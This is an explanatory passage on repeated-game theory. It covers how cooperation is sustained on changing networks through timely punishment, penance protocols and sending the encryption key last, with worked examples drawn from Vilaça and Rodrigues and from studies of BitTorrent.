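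Economists have taken a similar approach to fixed networks. Nava and Piccione (2014), in *Efficiency in repeated games with local interaction and uncertain local monitoring*, study players who each deal with a fixed set of opponents and know only their own set. If players rule out no possible network, efficient outcomes are possible in sequential equilibria that do not depend on players' other beliefs about the network. Ben can tell his neighbours about Ana in any later round if links persist, but if links come and go, he has to meet the right agent at the right time.

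### How news reaches a punisher

Suppose that Ana defects against Ben in round 1, and that these meetings follow:

- Round 2: Ben meets Carla.
- Round 3: Ana meets Carla and Dev.
- Round 4: Carla meets Dev.
- Round 5: Ana meets Dev.

Ben can tell Carla in round 2, and Carla can tell Dev in round 4. The 2011 survey *Temporal Networks* describes such a chain as a time-respecting path and allows successive contacts to happen at the same time. In Vilaça and Rodrigues's model, each step must happen in a later round than the one before, because agents learn what happened only at the end of a round.

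They call the resulting relation causal influence. Agent j at round m influences agent l at a later round m′ if j and l are the same agent, since agents remember. Otherwise, j must meet some agent o after round m and before round m′, and o at the round of that meeting must influence l at round m′.

*Temporal networks as a modeling framework* (2021) defines latency as the shortest time such a path takes. After round 1, the latency from Ben is one round to Carla and three to Dev. Dev can reach Carla in round 4, but Carla could have reached Ben only in round 2, so nothing Dev knows can ever get back to Ben. On a static network, a message could travel either way, as *Temporal networks of face-to-face human interactions* (2013) points out.

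The four agents are never all connected in the same round, yet the news still spreads. Michail, Chatzigiannakis and Spirakis (2012) study such networks. They drop the usual requirement that the network be connected at every instant and require only that some new influence occur within every window of a given length.

A punishment opportunity is a later meeting between the defector and an agent whom the victim's news could have reached without passing through the defector. Ana's defection against Ben creates two such opportunities, when she meets Carla in round 3 and Dev in round 5. Dev cannot punish her in round 3 because he has not yet met anyone who knows about the defection.

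Vilaça and Rodrigues also limit how long punishment may take. With a window of ρ rounds, an opportunity to punish a defection in round m must come before round m + ρ. A window of 3 therefore covers rounds 1 to 3 here, so only Carla's opportunity counts. A window of 5 also takes in Dev's. Small changes to the meetings make a large difference:

| Change to the meetings | Opportunities within window 3 | Opportunities within window 5 |
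|---|---|---|
| None | Carla in round 3 | Carla in round 3, Dev in round 5 |
| Carla and Dev do not meet in round 4 | Carla in round 3 | Carla in round 3 |
| Ben meets Carla in round 3, not round 2 | None | Dev in round 5 |
| Ben never meets Carla | None | None |
| Ben never meets Carla but meets Ana again in round 4 | None | Ben in round 4 |

If Ben meets Carla in round 3, she is dealing with Ana at the same time and learns of the defection too late to act on it, though she can still warn Dev.

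If Ben and Carla never meet, both opportunities to punish Ana disappear, even though her own meetings are unchanged. She still deals with Carla once and with Dev twice, but neither can know what she did, so she can avoid punishment by treating them as she would have anyway. Cases like this are why Vilaça and Rodrigues find that cooperation requires an opportunity for punishment within a fixed window after every exchange.

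Ben's own opportunity in the last row follows from the definition of influence, because his memory carries the news to the later round.

Opportunities for punishment can also be very uneven within a single exchange. Suppose Ben had cheated Ana in round 1 instead. His only later meeting is with Carla in round 2, before Ana has spoken to anyone. Nobody on this graph could punish him, although two agents could punish Ana for cheating him.

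These opportunities to punish depend only on the graph and the exchange in question. The graph is fixed, so an observer who knew it could list them all before anyone moved. But Carla learns what Ana did only if Ben tells her, and whether she then punishes Ana depends on her strategy. Vilaça therefore writes that the punisher "may have been informed".

### Why a path through the offender does not count

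Now suppose that Carla and Dev do not meet in round 4, and that Ana meets Dev again in round 7. A time-ordered path still connects Ben to Dev before round 7. Ben tells Carla in round 2, Carla tells Ana in round 3, and Ana could tell Dev in round 5. But Ana would have to report her own defection. She can instead send Dev whatever she would have sent if she had not defected, so he does not learn of the defection. Vilaça and Rodrigues therefore require influence without interference, which means that the offender cannot be one of the agents who relay the news.

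This reduces the number of possible punishers, but never to zero. If news reaches Ana on its way to somebody else, whoever brought it to her heard it without her help and was meeting her at the time. That meeting is itself an earlier punishment opportunity, which here is Carla's in round 3. Vilaça and Rodrigues use this equivalence in a proof without explaining why it holds.

The same reasoning applies if Ana is linked to both Ben and Carla in every round, but Ben and Carla are never linked to each other. Although the network is always connected, Carla never hears from Ben about Ana, so she can't punish Ana for defecting against him. Ben can punish Ana himself when they meet in the next round, so deterrence here depends on retaliation within the pair.

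### Punishers who never heard of the first defection

So far each opportunity has belonged to one exchange, but over a longer stretch of play, an agent who could not have heard of a defection can still help punish it. Vilaça and Rodrigues show this with three punishers, here called Eli, Fay and Gus.

Ana deals with Ben in one round and with Carla in the next. Later she meets Eli, Fay and Gus. Eli could have heard from both Ben and Carla, but Fay and Gus could have heard only about what happened to Carla. The agents use the following scheme:

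| Ana defects against | Who punishes her | Punishments |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 0 |
| Ben only | Eli | 1 |
| Carla only | Fay and Gus | 2 |
| Ben and Carla | Fay and Gus | 2 |

Fay and Gus do the same thing in the last two rows because they cannot tell those cases apart. If Eli hears that Ana cheated Carla, he does not punish her. If Ana cheats both Ben and Carla, she receives two punishments for two defections. One of them is in effect for cheating Ben, although neither Fay nor Gus knows that she did.

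By the one-shot-deviation principle, it is enough to check one deviation at a time. Cheating Ben and then behaving raises Ana's total number of punishments from 0 to 1. Cheating Carla raises it from 1 to 2 if she has already cheated Ben, and from 0 to 2 if she has not. Every defection therefore adds at least one punishment. If Ana will cheat Carla anyway, cheating Ben first adds no further punishment, but she still suffers two punishments for two defections. Each defection raises her payoff by 1 and each punishment lowers it by more than 1, so she loses overall if she is patient enough.

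A simpler scheme would also work here, in which Eli punishes only what Ana did to Ben and Fay punishes only what Ana did to Carla. But a proof that no scheme can work must rule out the roundabout ones too, and Vilaça and Rodrigues need such a proof for networks that agents cannot tell apart. They therefore define a larger set, Φ. For a given offender, graph and round m, it contains the punishment opportunities that follow any of the offender's exchanges from round m on. Vilaça states explicitly that the opportunity itself must come before round m + ρ.

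In the original example with Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, the set Φ from round 1 with a window of 5 contains Carla in round 3 and Dev in round 5, the same two opportunities as before. If Ben never meets Carla, Dev in round 5 is still in the set, because he could punish Ana for cheating him or Carla in round 3. But if Ana cheats only Ben, Dev can't help him, because the news can't reach Dev and there is no later defection for Dev to punish instead.

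## How soon must punishment be possible?

In the example, Carla can punish Ana two rounds after Ana cheats Ben, and Dev can punish her four rounds after. Vilaça and Rodrigues prove that cooperation requires a single limit on such delays for all exchanges. Their condition, timely punishments, is that, for some number ρ, each agent in every exchange on every evolving graph in G* faces a punishment opportunity fewer than ρ rounds later.

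The condition fails if even one exchange on one possible graph leaves an agent whom nobody can ever punish. It also fails if punishment always becomes possible eventually but can take arbitrarily long. For example, suppose Ana and Ben meet only each other, in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. At each meeting, either can punish what the other did at their previous meeting, but the gaps keep doubling, so no fixed window covers every gap.

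If the condition fails, no protocol can make agents cooperate in every exchange and also be an oblivious-adversary equilibrium. This holds for any kind of punishment, any amount of memory and any discount factor below 1. To prove it, Vilaça and Rodrigues suppose such a protocol exists and find an agent who would do better by cheating once and hiding it.

### Cheating once and hiding it

In the version of the example where Ben meets Carla in round 3, when she is already dealing with Ana, Dev has the earliest opportunity to punish, in round 5. Suppose the protocol requires all four agents to cooperate, pass on news of any defection, and punish defectors.

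In round 1, Ana sends Ben nothing. Both act at the same moment, so she still receives content from him. From then on she keeps an imaginary history of the game that matches her real memory, except that in it she sent Ben his content. After each round she adds what her partners really did. For each move, she does what the protocol would require after the imaginary history, randomising with the prescribed odds if it calls for a random choice.

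In round 3, Ana therefore sends Carla and Dev exactly what she would have sent them if she had been honest. To do this, she only has to remember what she is pretending to have done, and she doesn't need to know anything about the network.

After round 1, only Ben knows that Ana defected. Carla learns of it at the end of round 3, and Dev at the end of round 4. Everyone Ana deals with behaves as if she had cooperated until she meets Dev in round 5.

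The general proof goes round by round. Suppose that, up to some round, the agents whom Ben's news could not have reached have seen the same things, with the same probabilities, as if Ana had been honest. Any agent still out of reach after the next round can have met only Ana and others who were out of reach. They all act as they would have if Ana had been honest, so the agent again sees nothing different. Ana's partners are all out of reach until the first punishment opportunity, because a meeting with anyone the news could have reached would be such an opportunity. Their behaviour towards her therefore doesn't change before then.

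Even if a protocol requires Ana to show later partners a receipt from Ben, a receipt included in his message during a one-step exchange can't prove that she cooperated, because he sends that message before he knows whether she has sent hers. He could issue a truthful receipt only at a later meeting, when he could also punish her himself.

### What a delay costs

Until the first punishment opportunity, Ana's payoffs are the same as if she had cooperated, except that she has saved the cost of sending to Ben, which is 1. Vilaça and Rodrigues compare this saving with the most she could lose afterwards. Let y be the largest difference between any two payoffs in one interaction, and n the number of agents. Ana has fewer than n partners in a round, so punishment can't cost her more than yn per round. If it starts ρ rounds after the defection and never ends, her discounted loss is at most

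δ^ρ·y·n + δ^(ρ+1)·y·n + … = δ^ρ·y·n/(1 − δ).

If this is less than 1, cheating pays. The loss shrinks towards zero as ρ grows. Without timely punishments, some exchange on some graph has a delay at least that long, however large ρ is. At least one agent therefore gains by deviating, so the supposed protocol is not an equilibrium. (An earlier line of the proof leaves out the factor n when choosing ρ, but a larger ρ repairs the slip.)

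With δ = 0.95, y = 5 and n = 10, the harshest lifelong punishment would reduce Ana's discounted payoff by 1,000 if it started at once. If it starts 135 rounds later, it reduces her discounted payoff by slightly less than 1 and no longer deters her. If 1 − δ is the chance that the game ends after each round, the game has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting that long.

This bound rests on a deliberate overstatement of what punishers can do. For example, if an agent gains 4 from an exchange and loses nothing by receiving, y is 5. Losing cooperation with all nine other agents would reduce its payoff by 27 per round, not 50. Such a boycott would still deter cheating if it started up to 122 rounds later, so the overstatement changes the deadline by only about a tenth.

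Milder punishments have to come much sooner. The table gives the longest delay, in rounds, at which a punishment still outweighs a saving of 1.

| Punishment | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, costing 2 | 6 | 13 | 68 |
| Once, costing 5 | 15 | 31 | 160 |
| For life, costing 50 per round | 58 | 134 | 847 |

A delay of 13 rounds corresponds to a window of 14, since the opportunity to punish must come before round m + ρ. Making punishments harsher is a poor substitute for making them prompt. At δ = 0.95, making a punishment ten times as harsh extends the deadline by only about 45 rounds.

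A long delay late in the game can also destroy cooperation early on. Ana and Ben from the earlier example meet in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with δ = 0.95 and y = 5. In round 64, their next meeting is 64 rounds away. The largest possible difference in their total later payoffs is then worth only about 0.19, so both defect in that round and at every later meeting. This makes round 32 in effect a known last round, so cooperation unravels from there back to round 1.

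Delays with a known upper limit weaken deterrence much less. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2010) studies players who observe one another's actions after fixed delays. In its three-player prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 per round if all cooperate, while a lone defector earns 4. The defector's payoff falls to 2 once one other player defects in response, and to 1 once everyone defects. If all three players see every action by the end of the round, the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation when δ is at least 1/3. If two of the players see each other's actions one round late, the threshold rises to about 0.414.

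If at least one other player sees each defection without delay, longer delays between some players raise the threshold further, but never above one half. That player's response alone reduces the offender's payoff by 1 per round, which is enough to deter defection when δ is one half. The threshold therefore depends more on how soon the first punisher can act than on how long everyone takes to join in.

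Suppose instead that all the news can arrive up to nine rounds late. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) handles this case by using Ellison's method to split play into ten interleaved games. By the time a game is played again, everyone has seen what happened in it the last time, so each game works as if there were no delay, but with a discount factor of δ¹⁰. For δ¹⁰ to reach Kinateder's threshold of 1/3, δ must be at least about 0.896. The same method works for any fixed limit on the delay, as long as the players are patient enough. In this model, however, news arrives by itself, whereas in a changing network agents have to carry it to somebody who will meet the offender.

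### Who sends last?

So far, both agents have sent their messages at the same time. In his thesis, Vilaça also allows an exchange to take several steps within one round, so that each agent can react to what its partner has just done. Suppose Ana and Ben take turns sending each other pieces of a file, with Ana sending first and Ben last. If Ana withholds a piece, Ben can withhold his next one. Ana can do the same to Ben unless he withholds his final piece, because by then she has sent her whole file.

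Cutting the files into smaller pieces doesn't solve the problem if nobody can punish Ben later, because he will keep his final piece. Ana expects this, so she gains nothing by sending hers. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier piece, back to the first, so they exchange nothing. But if somebody can punish Ben in time, he sends his final piece, and immediate retaliation can protect all the others. No third party needs to be able to punish Ana.

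Vilaça's corresponding condition, weak timely punishments, says that in every exchange at least one of the two agents must face a punishment opportunity within the fixed window. He proves that no protocol can sustain cooperation without it, however many steps an exchange has. In the proof, the agent who sends the last message withholds it and then hides the defection as Ana did. The partner has nothing left to withhold. It could threaten to send useless messages or to demand extra ones, but whichever agent had to send the last of those would gain by withholding it.

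If the exchange has only one step, both agents send last. Each could cheat without immediate retaliation, so both must face a later punisher. The strong condition requires this, and also that news of a defection in the last step of one meeting can reach a punisher before the first step of a later one. The timely-punishments condition in Vilaça and Rodrigues's paper also covers both agents, because their proof deals with simultaneous exchanges.

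In the original four-agent example, Ana faces later punishers for what she does in round 1, but Ben faces none. Their exchange meets the weak condition but not the strong one, so it can work only if Ben sends first and Ana last. To arrange this, they must know who faces a later punisher, which agents who see only their current neighbours may not know. Vilaça shows only that the weak condition is necessary, and the multi-step protocol he proves to be an equilibrium relies on the strong one.

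Several steps can also help by reducing how much Ben gains from withholding his last message. Suppose δ = 0.95 and a single punishment lowers his payoff by 2. If sending the last message lowers his payoff by 1, the punishment deters him only if it comes within 13 rounds. If sending it lowers his payoff by 0.01, the punishment can come up to 103 rounds later and still deter him.

### Groups that rarely mix

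Vilaça and Rodrigues give BitTorrent as an example of a real network that may not meet the condition. In this file-sharing system, everyone downloading the same file joins a "swarm" and trades pieces of it. People with similar tastes meet often, and people with different tastes meet only occasionally. Suppose Ana usually downloads old films, Ben usually downloads football matches, and they meet once while downloading the same concert recording. If Ana cheats Ben, he can warn other football fans, but they never deal with her, and the film fans who do may never hear his warning.

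Measurements of BitTorrent confirm that a cheated user seldom meets the cheater again. Piatek, Isdal and colleagues tracked 55,523 swarms during August 2007 for *One hop Reputations for Peer to Peer File Sharing Workloads*. More than 91.5 per cent of the pairs of users who shared one swarm never shared another that month. That figure assumes that users never left a swarm after joining it. If they stayed for only eight hours, the chance of meeting again was below 1 per cent.

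News could have travelled much further than the victims did. A few users took part in many swarms, and 97 per cent of users were connected either directly or through one of the 2,000 most popular users. Ben might therefore tell a popular user, who could warn the film fans. These connections make the separation between groups less of a problem, but they don't show that BitTorrent meets the condition. The figure doesn't reflect the order of meetings, so a connection may have come too late to carry a warning. The other 3 per cent of users weren't connected in this way, and the condition allows no exceptions.

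BitTorrent also has a problem like the last sender's. Its software favours partners who are currently sending data fastest, which gives users some reason to upload while they are still downloading. Once they have the whole file, nobody in the swarm has anything left to withhold from them. Piatek and colleagues partly blame this for a shortage of copies. They estimate that if users stayed for a week instead of a day, the number of available copies of a typical file would triple. Rewarding users who stay would require other people to treat them better in later swarms.

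But BitTorrent does not fit the theorem perfectly, because its users partly determine their own connections. Vilaça himself writes that models in which agents build the network suit such systems better.

### A guarantee is more than a good bet

The theorem concerns protocols that require cooperation in every exchange and deter cheating on every possible graph. It does not rule out a protocol that does not require cooperation in some exchanges. For example, a protocol could let film fans and football fans refuse to trade with each other, if they can recognise the exchanges that nobody can protect. The theorem also does not show that cheating benefits the cheater on average when the condition fails.

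Suppose that after Ana cheats Ben, an informed punisher has a 10 per cent chance of meeting her in each later round, and that she loses 5 at the first such meeting. The wait has no upper limit, so the condition fails if G* includes every possible sequence of meetings. In 3.8 per cent of cases, the wait is more than 31 rounds, which at δ = 0.95 is too long for the punishment to deter her. Ana would cheat if she knew she was in one of these cases, but if she knows only the odds, she cooperates, because cheating would save her 1 and she would expect to lose about 3.3 from the punishment.

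The threat would still be just strong enough if the chance of meeting a punisher were only 1 in 76 per round. That is an average wait of 76 rounds, well over twice the limit for a fixed delay. Random delays deter better than fixed ones with the same average because meeting a punisher a given number of rounds earlier than average raises the expected loss more than meeting one the same number of rounds later lowers it.

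Fudenberg and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind for two players. The delay before a player learns what the other did may be random and have no upper limit. Patient players can still sustain cooperation if the chance that the news never arrives is small enough and the news is nearly always accurate when it arrives. The players again rotate between several games, using enough of them that news about a game has nearly always arrived before they return to it. Their strategies also have to handle the rare cases in which the news has not arrived. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to more than two players who cannot talk to each other.

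Deterrence on average is less reassuring when the tempted agent knows more than the designer. A traveller who buys something on credit on her last day in town may know that she will never again deal with anyone who hears she didn't pay. Most of the seller's customers will be back, but that doesn't deter her. Requiring deterrence on every possible graph guards against such cases.

Vilaça concludes that no protocol can sustain cooperation if agents may believe anything about how the network will evolve. They must be able to rule out networks in which punishment could come too late, though they don't need to know exact probabilities.

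## Can penalties for all recent accusations deter defection?

Timely punishments make deterrence possible, but agents also need a rule for how to respond when they learn of a defection. The simplest rule is to refuse to serve the offender for a fixed time. *On the Effectiveness of Punishments in a Repeated Epidemic Dissemination Game* (Vilaça and Rodrigues, 2013) analyses this rule on a network whose links never change. A source sends a stream of messages, such as pieces of a live video, and machines forward them to their neighbours. In each stage of the game, the machines pass on a batch of messages and then learn who defected.

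A machine gains β for each message it receives and loses γ each time it forwards one. It is supposed to forward each message to each neighbour with an agreed probability, and it defects if it uses a lower probability. For the next τ stages, the punishers and the offender forward nothing to each other.

The paper evaluates a scheme by the benefit-to-cost ratios, β/γ, at which it is an equilibrium for sufficiently patient machines. No scheme works unless this ratio exceeds the average number of times a machine has to forward each message, because otherwise the machine would do better to leave.

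### Cutting off the offender

Who punishes mainly determines how much more than this minimum a scheme needs. Suppose a machine has seven neighbours that all have every message, and each neighbour forwards each message to it with probability one half. The machine misses a message only if all seven fail to forward it, which happens once in 128 messages. The machine itself forwards each message 3.5 times on average, so β/γ must be above 3.5 under any scheme.

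If the machine stops forwarding to one neighbour and only that neighbour retaliates, it misses one message in 64 rather than one in 128, an added loss of less than 1 per cent of its messages. It saves half a forward on each message it receives, even during the punishment, when neither machine forwards to the other. Even lifelong retaliation deters this only if β/γ exceeds 66.5. With 14 neighbours, the ratio would have to exceed about 8,200, because each neighbour matters less in a more reliable network.

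If all seven neighbours stop forwarding, the offender receives nothing, so it may as well cheat all seven at once. It then saves 3.5γ per message for one stage but loses β − 3.5γ per message in each of the next τ stages. This deters a very patient offender when β/γ is above 3.5(1 + 1/τ).

| Who punishes | One stage (τ = 1) | Ten stages (τ = 10) | For life |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim only | 130 | 72.9 | 66.5 |
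| All neighbours | 7 | 3.85 | 3.5 |

The general result for punishment by all neighbours has c/τ instead of 1/τ. The constant c accounts for earlier punishments still under way, which make deliveries uneven from one stage to the next.

These figures assume public monitoring, in which every machine learns of every defection at the end of the stage. Under private monitoring, accusations travel along the network's links, with delays, and cannot pass through the accused. Some networks then provide no deterrent. In a tree, messages flow from the source down the branches, so a machine that stops forwarding harms only the machines below it, which supply it with nothing. A one-way ring that the source feeds at a single point also provides no deterrent, because the first machine in the ring does not depend on the others.

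Extra routes from the source make delivery more reliable, but they can weaken punishment. Suppose a machine has two suppliers and only one of them can hear of its defections. As the forwarding probabilities approach 1, the other supplier alone provides almost every message, and no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough to deter defection. The same can happen if both suppliers hear of the defection but punish at different times. If one stops forwarding in stages 2 to 4 and the other in stages 5 to 7, the machine always has a supplier.

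Vilaça and Rodrigues therefore make all suppliers end their punishment in the same stage, after they have all punished together for τ stages. If τ is at least one stage longer than the longest delay, the required ratio is again within a constant factor of the minimum. But long punishments do more harm when an accusation is mistaken, and they cannot fully make up for long delays. If β is twice what a machine spends on forwarding each message, even lifelong punishment requires a discount factor of about 0.93 when the longest delay is ten stages, and about 0.97 when it is twenty.

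### Penance before trade

Suppliers cannot coordinate in this way on a changing network. Ana's partners in round 5 may be agents she has never dealt with, and an informed agent may meet her only once. In their 2016 paper, Vilaça and Rodrigues use a punishment that one agent can carry out in one meeting without giving up the trade. Every agent keeps reports on whether each of the others defected against anybody in each of the last ρ rounds. A report of a defection is an accusation. When two agents meet, they go through three phases:

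1. They show each other the accusations they hold against each other, and pass on their reports about everyone else.
2. Each sends its partner one penance for every accusation that the partner holds against it. A penance is a message with no useful content, and sending it costs π.
3. If both have done all this, they send each other the content they want.

If an agent withholds its content in phase 3, its partner records an accusation for that round and passes it on at later meetings. If an agent refuses to pay in phase 2, its partner breaks off the meeting but makes no accusation. An accusation expires after ρ rounds, whether or not the offender pays. Until then, every informed agent who meets the offender demands a penance.

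Suppose that the group in the original example has a fifth member, that ρ = 4, π = 6 and β = 30, and that receiving messages costs nothing. After Ana cheats Ben in round 1, Carla demands a penance in round 3, so Ana earns 30 − 1 − 6 = 23 from that meeting instead of 29. Dev has not yet heard about the defection and trades as usual, but he too demands a penance in round 5. At δ = 0.95, the two penances reduce Ana's discounted payoff by about 10.3, while cheating Ben raised it by 1.

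Carla cannot force Ana to pay in round 3. But Ana would lose content worth 30 by refusing, and would save only the penance and the cost of sending her own content, 7 in all. Refusing brings no later penalty and paying brings no later relief, so her choice affects only this meeting. The trade must therefore be worth more than everything she could save by leaving it, even if she defected in each of the last ρ rounds. This gives the paper's first condition:

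β > 1 + α + ρπ,

where α is the cost of receiving. In the example, β must exceed 25.

A lower β would cap the punishment. If β were 20, Ana would still pay for three accusations, since 1 + 18 is less than 20. With four, she would owe 24 and walk away. The fourth accusation would then lower her payoff by only 1, the profit she could still have made with three, instead of the intended 6.

The punisher also has to download the penances, which are junk. If downloading were a heavy burden, Carla would do better to keep quiet about the accusation. Vilaça and Rodrigues suggest that agents may neglect this burden when their connections download much faster than they upload.

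### Why nobody cheats at the last step

In phase 3 both partners send at the same time, so neither can respond to the other within the meeting. Ana could withhold content from all her partners in the same round, which would save her up to n − 1, where n is the number of agents. The reports record that she defected in that round but not how many agents she cheated. One penance may therefore have to outweigh many defections, and the paper's second condition is π > n.

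Under these two conditions, the protocol is an oblivious-adversary equilibrium for patient enough agents on any network with timely punishments. By the one-shot-deviation principle, the proof only has to compare what happens to Ana after a single defection with what would have happened without it. An agent ends up with the new accusation exactly when news from one of her victims can reach it without passing through her. What she does now has no effect on accusations about other rounds. In later rounds she therefore never owes less than she would have owed, and within the window there is at least one meeting at which she owes one penance more. Her trades otherwise continue as before. She gains at most n and loses at least δ^ρ·π, so the protocol deters her if

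δ^ρ·π ≥ n.

With n = 5, ρ = 4 and π = 6, this requires δ to be at least about 0.955. That threshold is higher than necessary. Ana has at most four partners in a round, and the first punisher must meet her within three rounds, so a δ of about 0.874 is enough.

Ana gains nothing by telling Dev that she has a clean record, because agents ignore what a partner reports about itself. In the pseudocode in Vilaça's thesis, agents only add accusations, so a favourable report from someone else cannot cancel one. Ana can refuse to pass an accusation on, but the definition of a punishment opportunity already excludes every route through her. The main difference from Pei's setting is that agents there could edit the records about themselves, while here other agents hold the evidence. Ana could still lie about others, which is a separate problem.

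In the thesis, each accusation requires n penances instead of one, so an agent may owe up to nρ of them at one meeting, and the first condition becomes β > 1 + nρπ when receiving is free. With five agents and π = 1.2, the figures are the same as before. The thesis defines valuable exchanges as requiring only that π be positive, but the end of its proof relies on π > 1, and the weaker condition is not enough. If π were 0.5, Ana could cheat four partners, save 4, and then meet only one informed agent before the accusation expired. Her five penances would reduce her payoff by 2.5, leaving her with a net gain of 1.5.

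*Seeking Relationship Support* (Miller and Tan, 2021) proposes something similar for people with lasting relationships. When two partners meet, they first say which of their common contacts, themselves included, they consider guilty. A guilty partner must then work hard, while the innocent one does just enough to keep the other willing to do so. Miller and Tan prefer this to shunning because people who shun an offender lose the income from that relationship. They then have less to lose by cheating each other, and cheating can spread. The guilty partner's hard work benefits the punisher, whereas a penance is pure waste. But agents can impose a penance on anyone they meet, whatever that agent has to offer.

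### Sending the key last

Because π must exceed n, β must exceed 1 + nρ even if receiving the content is no burden. For 100 agents and a window of ten rounds, the content's value must be more than a thousand times the burden of sending it. That may be true when two machines swap a short secret, but it is very unlikely to be when people swap films. The designer must also know β, or the penances might be so large that nobody would perform them.

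The remedy is to make the last step take little effort. Li, Clement and colleagues (2006) introduced this idea in *BAR Gossip* and call it delayed gratification. In their streaming protocol, two users agree which pieces of video to trade, send each other those pieces in encrypted form, and then swap the keys. Vilaça and Rodrigues adapt this to their three phases. Agents send the encrypted content with the accusations in phase 1, carry out penances in phase 2, and release the keys in phase 3.

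By phase 3, an agent has already paid for sending the content, and withholding the key saves only the cost of the key, κ. The penances can shrink accordingly. With n penances for each accusation, the conditions become

π > κ and β > 1 + nρπ.

Suppose costs are proportional to length and agents trade one-megabyte files with 32-byte keys, so κ is about 0.00003. If a penance costs twice as much as a key, 100 agents with a window of ten rounds need a β of only about 1.06, down from more than 1,000. Deterrence then requires δ¹⁰ to be at least one half, so δ must be at least about 0.93. Penances ten times as costly as a key would lower that threshold to about 0.79 and raise the required β to about 1.32.

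Vilaça and Rodrigues point out that the designer no longer has to know β, and can make a penance larger than a key and smaller than the content. This rule is a little too loose, because a penance nearly as large as the content would satisfy it but bring back almost all of the original requirement on β.

The method assumes that agents cannot break the encryption, and it requires them to pay before they can check what they have received. Vilaça responds that the equilibrium restricts beliefs so that an agent assumes its partner has followed the protocol, and therefore expects the encrypted message to be genuine. That is plausible in his model, where sending junk of the same length would save nothing, but less plausible if an agent might not have the content it promised.

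Li and colleagues rely on evidence instead of belief. Their users sign every message, so if a package's contents differ from what the two users agreed, the signed package proves that its sender cheated. An auditor who works for the broadcaster and has access to everyone's private keys can open the package and evict the sender. This requires a central authority, which a network of passing phones would not have.

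Sending accusations only in phase 1 also slows them down. In the thesis's basic protocol, agents repeat their accusations in all three phases, so news can cross up to three links in a round. With delayed keys, news crosses only one link in a round, and it must still reach a punisher within the window. Both versions also need partners to stay in contact long enough to send three messages each way, and two phones passing in the street may not be in range for that long.

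### How long should the window be?

The window must be long enough to cover the longest wait for a chance to punish on any network that the agents think possible. If it is shorter, some accusations expire before anyone can act on them, and an agent can cheat in those exchanges without being punished. A longer window protects more exchanges, but it makes all of them harder to sustain because an agent can accumulate more accusations, which raises the most it can owe at one meeting. Each penance must also be larger, because it may come later and count for less.

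For a given δ, a penance must cost at least n/δ^ρ, so β must exceed 1 + ρn/δ^ρ. The table gives the results for five agents with δ = 0.95 and no cost of receiving. The last column assumes that sending a key costs a thousandth as much as sending the content.

| Window (ρ) | Cost of one accusation at each meeting | β must exceed | β must exceed, with the key sent last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds | 6.1 | 25.6 | 1.02 |
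| 10 rounds | 8.4 | 84.5 | 1.08 |
| 20 rounds | 13.9 | 280 | 1.28 |
| 40 rounds | 38.9 | 1,557 | 2.56 |

Lengthening the window from 4 rounds to 40 multiplies the required benefit by about 60 in the basic version. The exchange that waits longest for a punisher determines the window, and therefore the required benefit, for everyone. If nearly all exchanges had a punisher within four rounds but a few had to wait for 40, agents would still need the 40-round window to deter cheating in every exchange. Sending the key last makes long windows practical, at least in a group this small.

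The window also determines how long a defection's effects last. The protocol is bounded, meaning it uses finite memory and returns to full cooperation within a fixed time. Full cooperation resumes ρ rounds after the last defection, when the final accusation expires.

Vilaça and Rodrigues assume that every message arrives, so in their model an honest agent never owes a penance. On a real network, a message lost in phase 3 would look like a defection. If the sender then met one informed agent in every round, it would lose about 25 in penances under the basic version with a window of 4 rounds, and more than 1,500 with a window of 40.

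## What goes wrong when punishers and offender cannot tell which network they are in?

The penance protocol doesn't work if partners have time for only one message each way, so Vilaça and Rodrigues also study exchanges in which the partners send one message each, at the same time. The benefit β has to exceed the cost of the exchange, if only slightly. If receiving is free, β only has to be above 1. They look for a single protocol that works for every such β, because agents seldom know what the content is worth to others.

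Vilaça examines the three ways a partner can punish an offender in a one-step exchange. The partner can deny the offender the content, demand a larger message than usual, or send a larger message to use up the offender's download capacity. Agents with spare capacity would hardly notice a larger download. The other two punishments can hurt the offender, but both have problems on a changing network.

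Several of these difficulties would disappear if everyone knew the network. In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, Benso (2025) studies a fixed network that all players know. News of a deviation reaches everyone within a limited time, and the players then punish the deviator together. A folk theorem holds if and only if the network stays connected when any one player is removed. When the network changes and agents see only part of it, a punisher may not know who else is punishing, and the offender may not know who has heard about the deviation.

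### When accepting a punishment looks like a new defection

In the usual scheme, the offender and the punisher both withhold their content, so both have to know that the punishment is due.

Vilaça and Rodrigues show what can go wrong with five agents, here called Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Eli. There are two possible networks, which differ at first only in whom Ben meets in round 2:

| Round | "Dev network" | "Carla network" |
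|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana meets Ben | Ana meets Ben |
| 2 | Ben meets Dev | Ben meets Carla |
| 3 | Ana meets Carla and Dev | Ana meets Carla and Dev |

Suppose Ana cheats Ben. On the Dev network, Dev hears of it in round 2, and he is the only one who can punish her in time. The protocol therefore requires Ana and Dev to withhold from each other in round 3. On the Carla network, Carla hears of it instead of Dev.

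Ana cannot see whom Ben meets in round 2, so the two networks look the same to her in round 3. The protocol therefore has to give her the same instruction on both, which is to withhold from Dev. On the Carla network, Dev then sends Ana his content and gets nothing back. As far as he can tell, an agent in good standing has just cheated him.

From round 4 on, the agents on the Carla network form a line with Ana in the middle. Ben and Carla are on one side of her, and Dev and Eli are on the other. Her neighbours are Ben and Eli in even rounds and Carla and Dev in odd ones. A punishment opportunity soon follows every exchange, so the network meets the timely-punishments condition. But all news between the two sides has to pass through Ana.

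Let L be the discounted amount that Ana later loses in her dealings with Dev and Eli if she withholds from Dev in round 3 instead of sending. Withholding saves her 1, so she follows the protocol only under these conditions:

| What Ana did in round 1 | What the protocol requires towards Dev | She complies only if |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with Ben | Send | L is at least 1 |
| Cheated Ben | Withhold | L is at most 1 |

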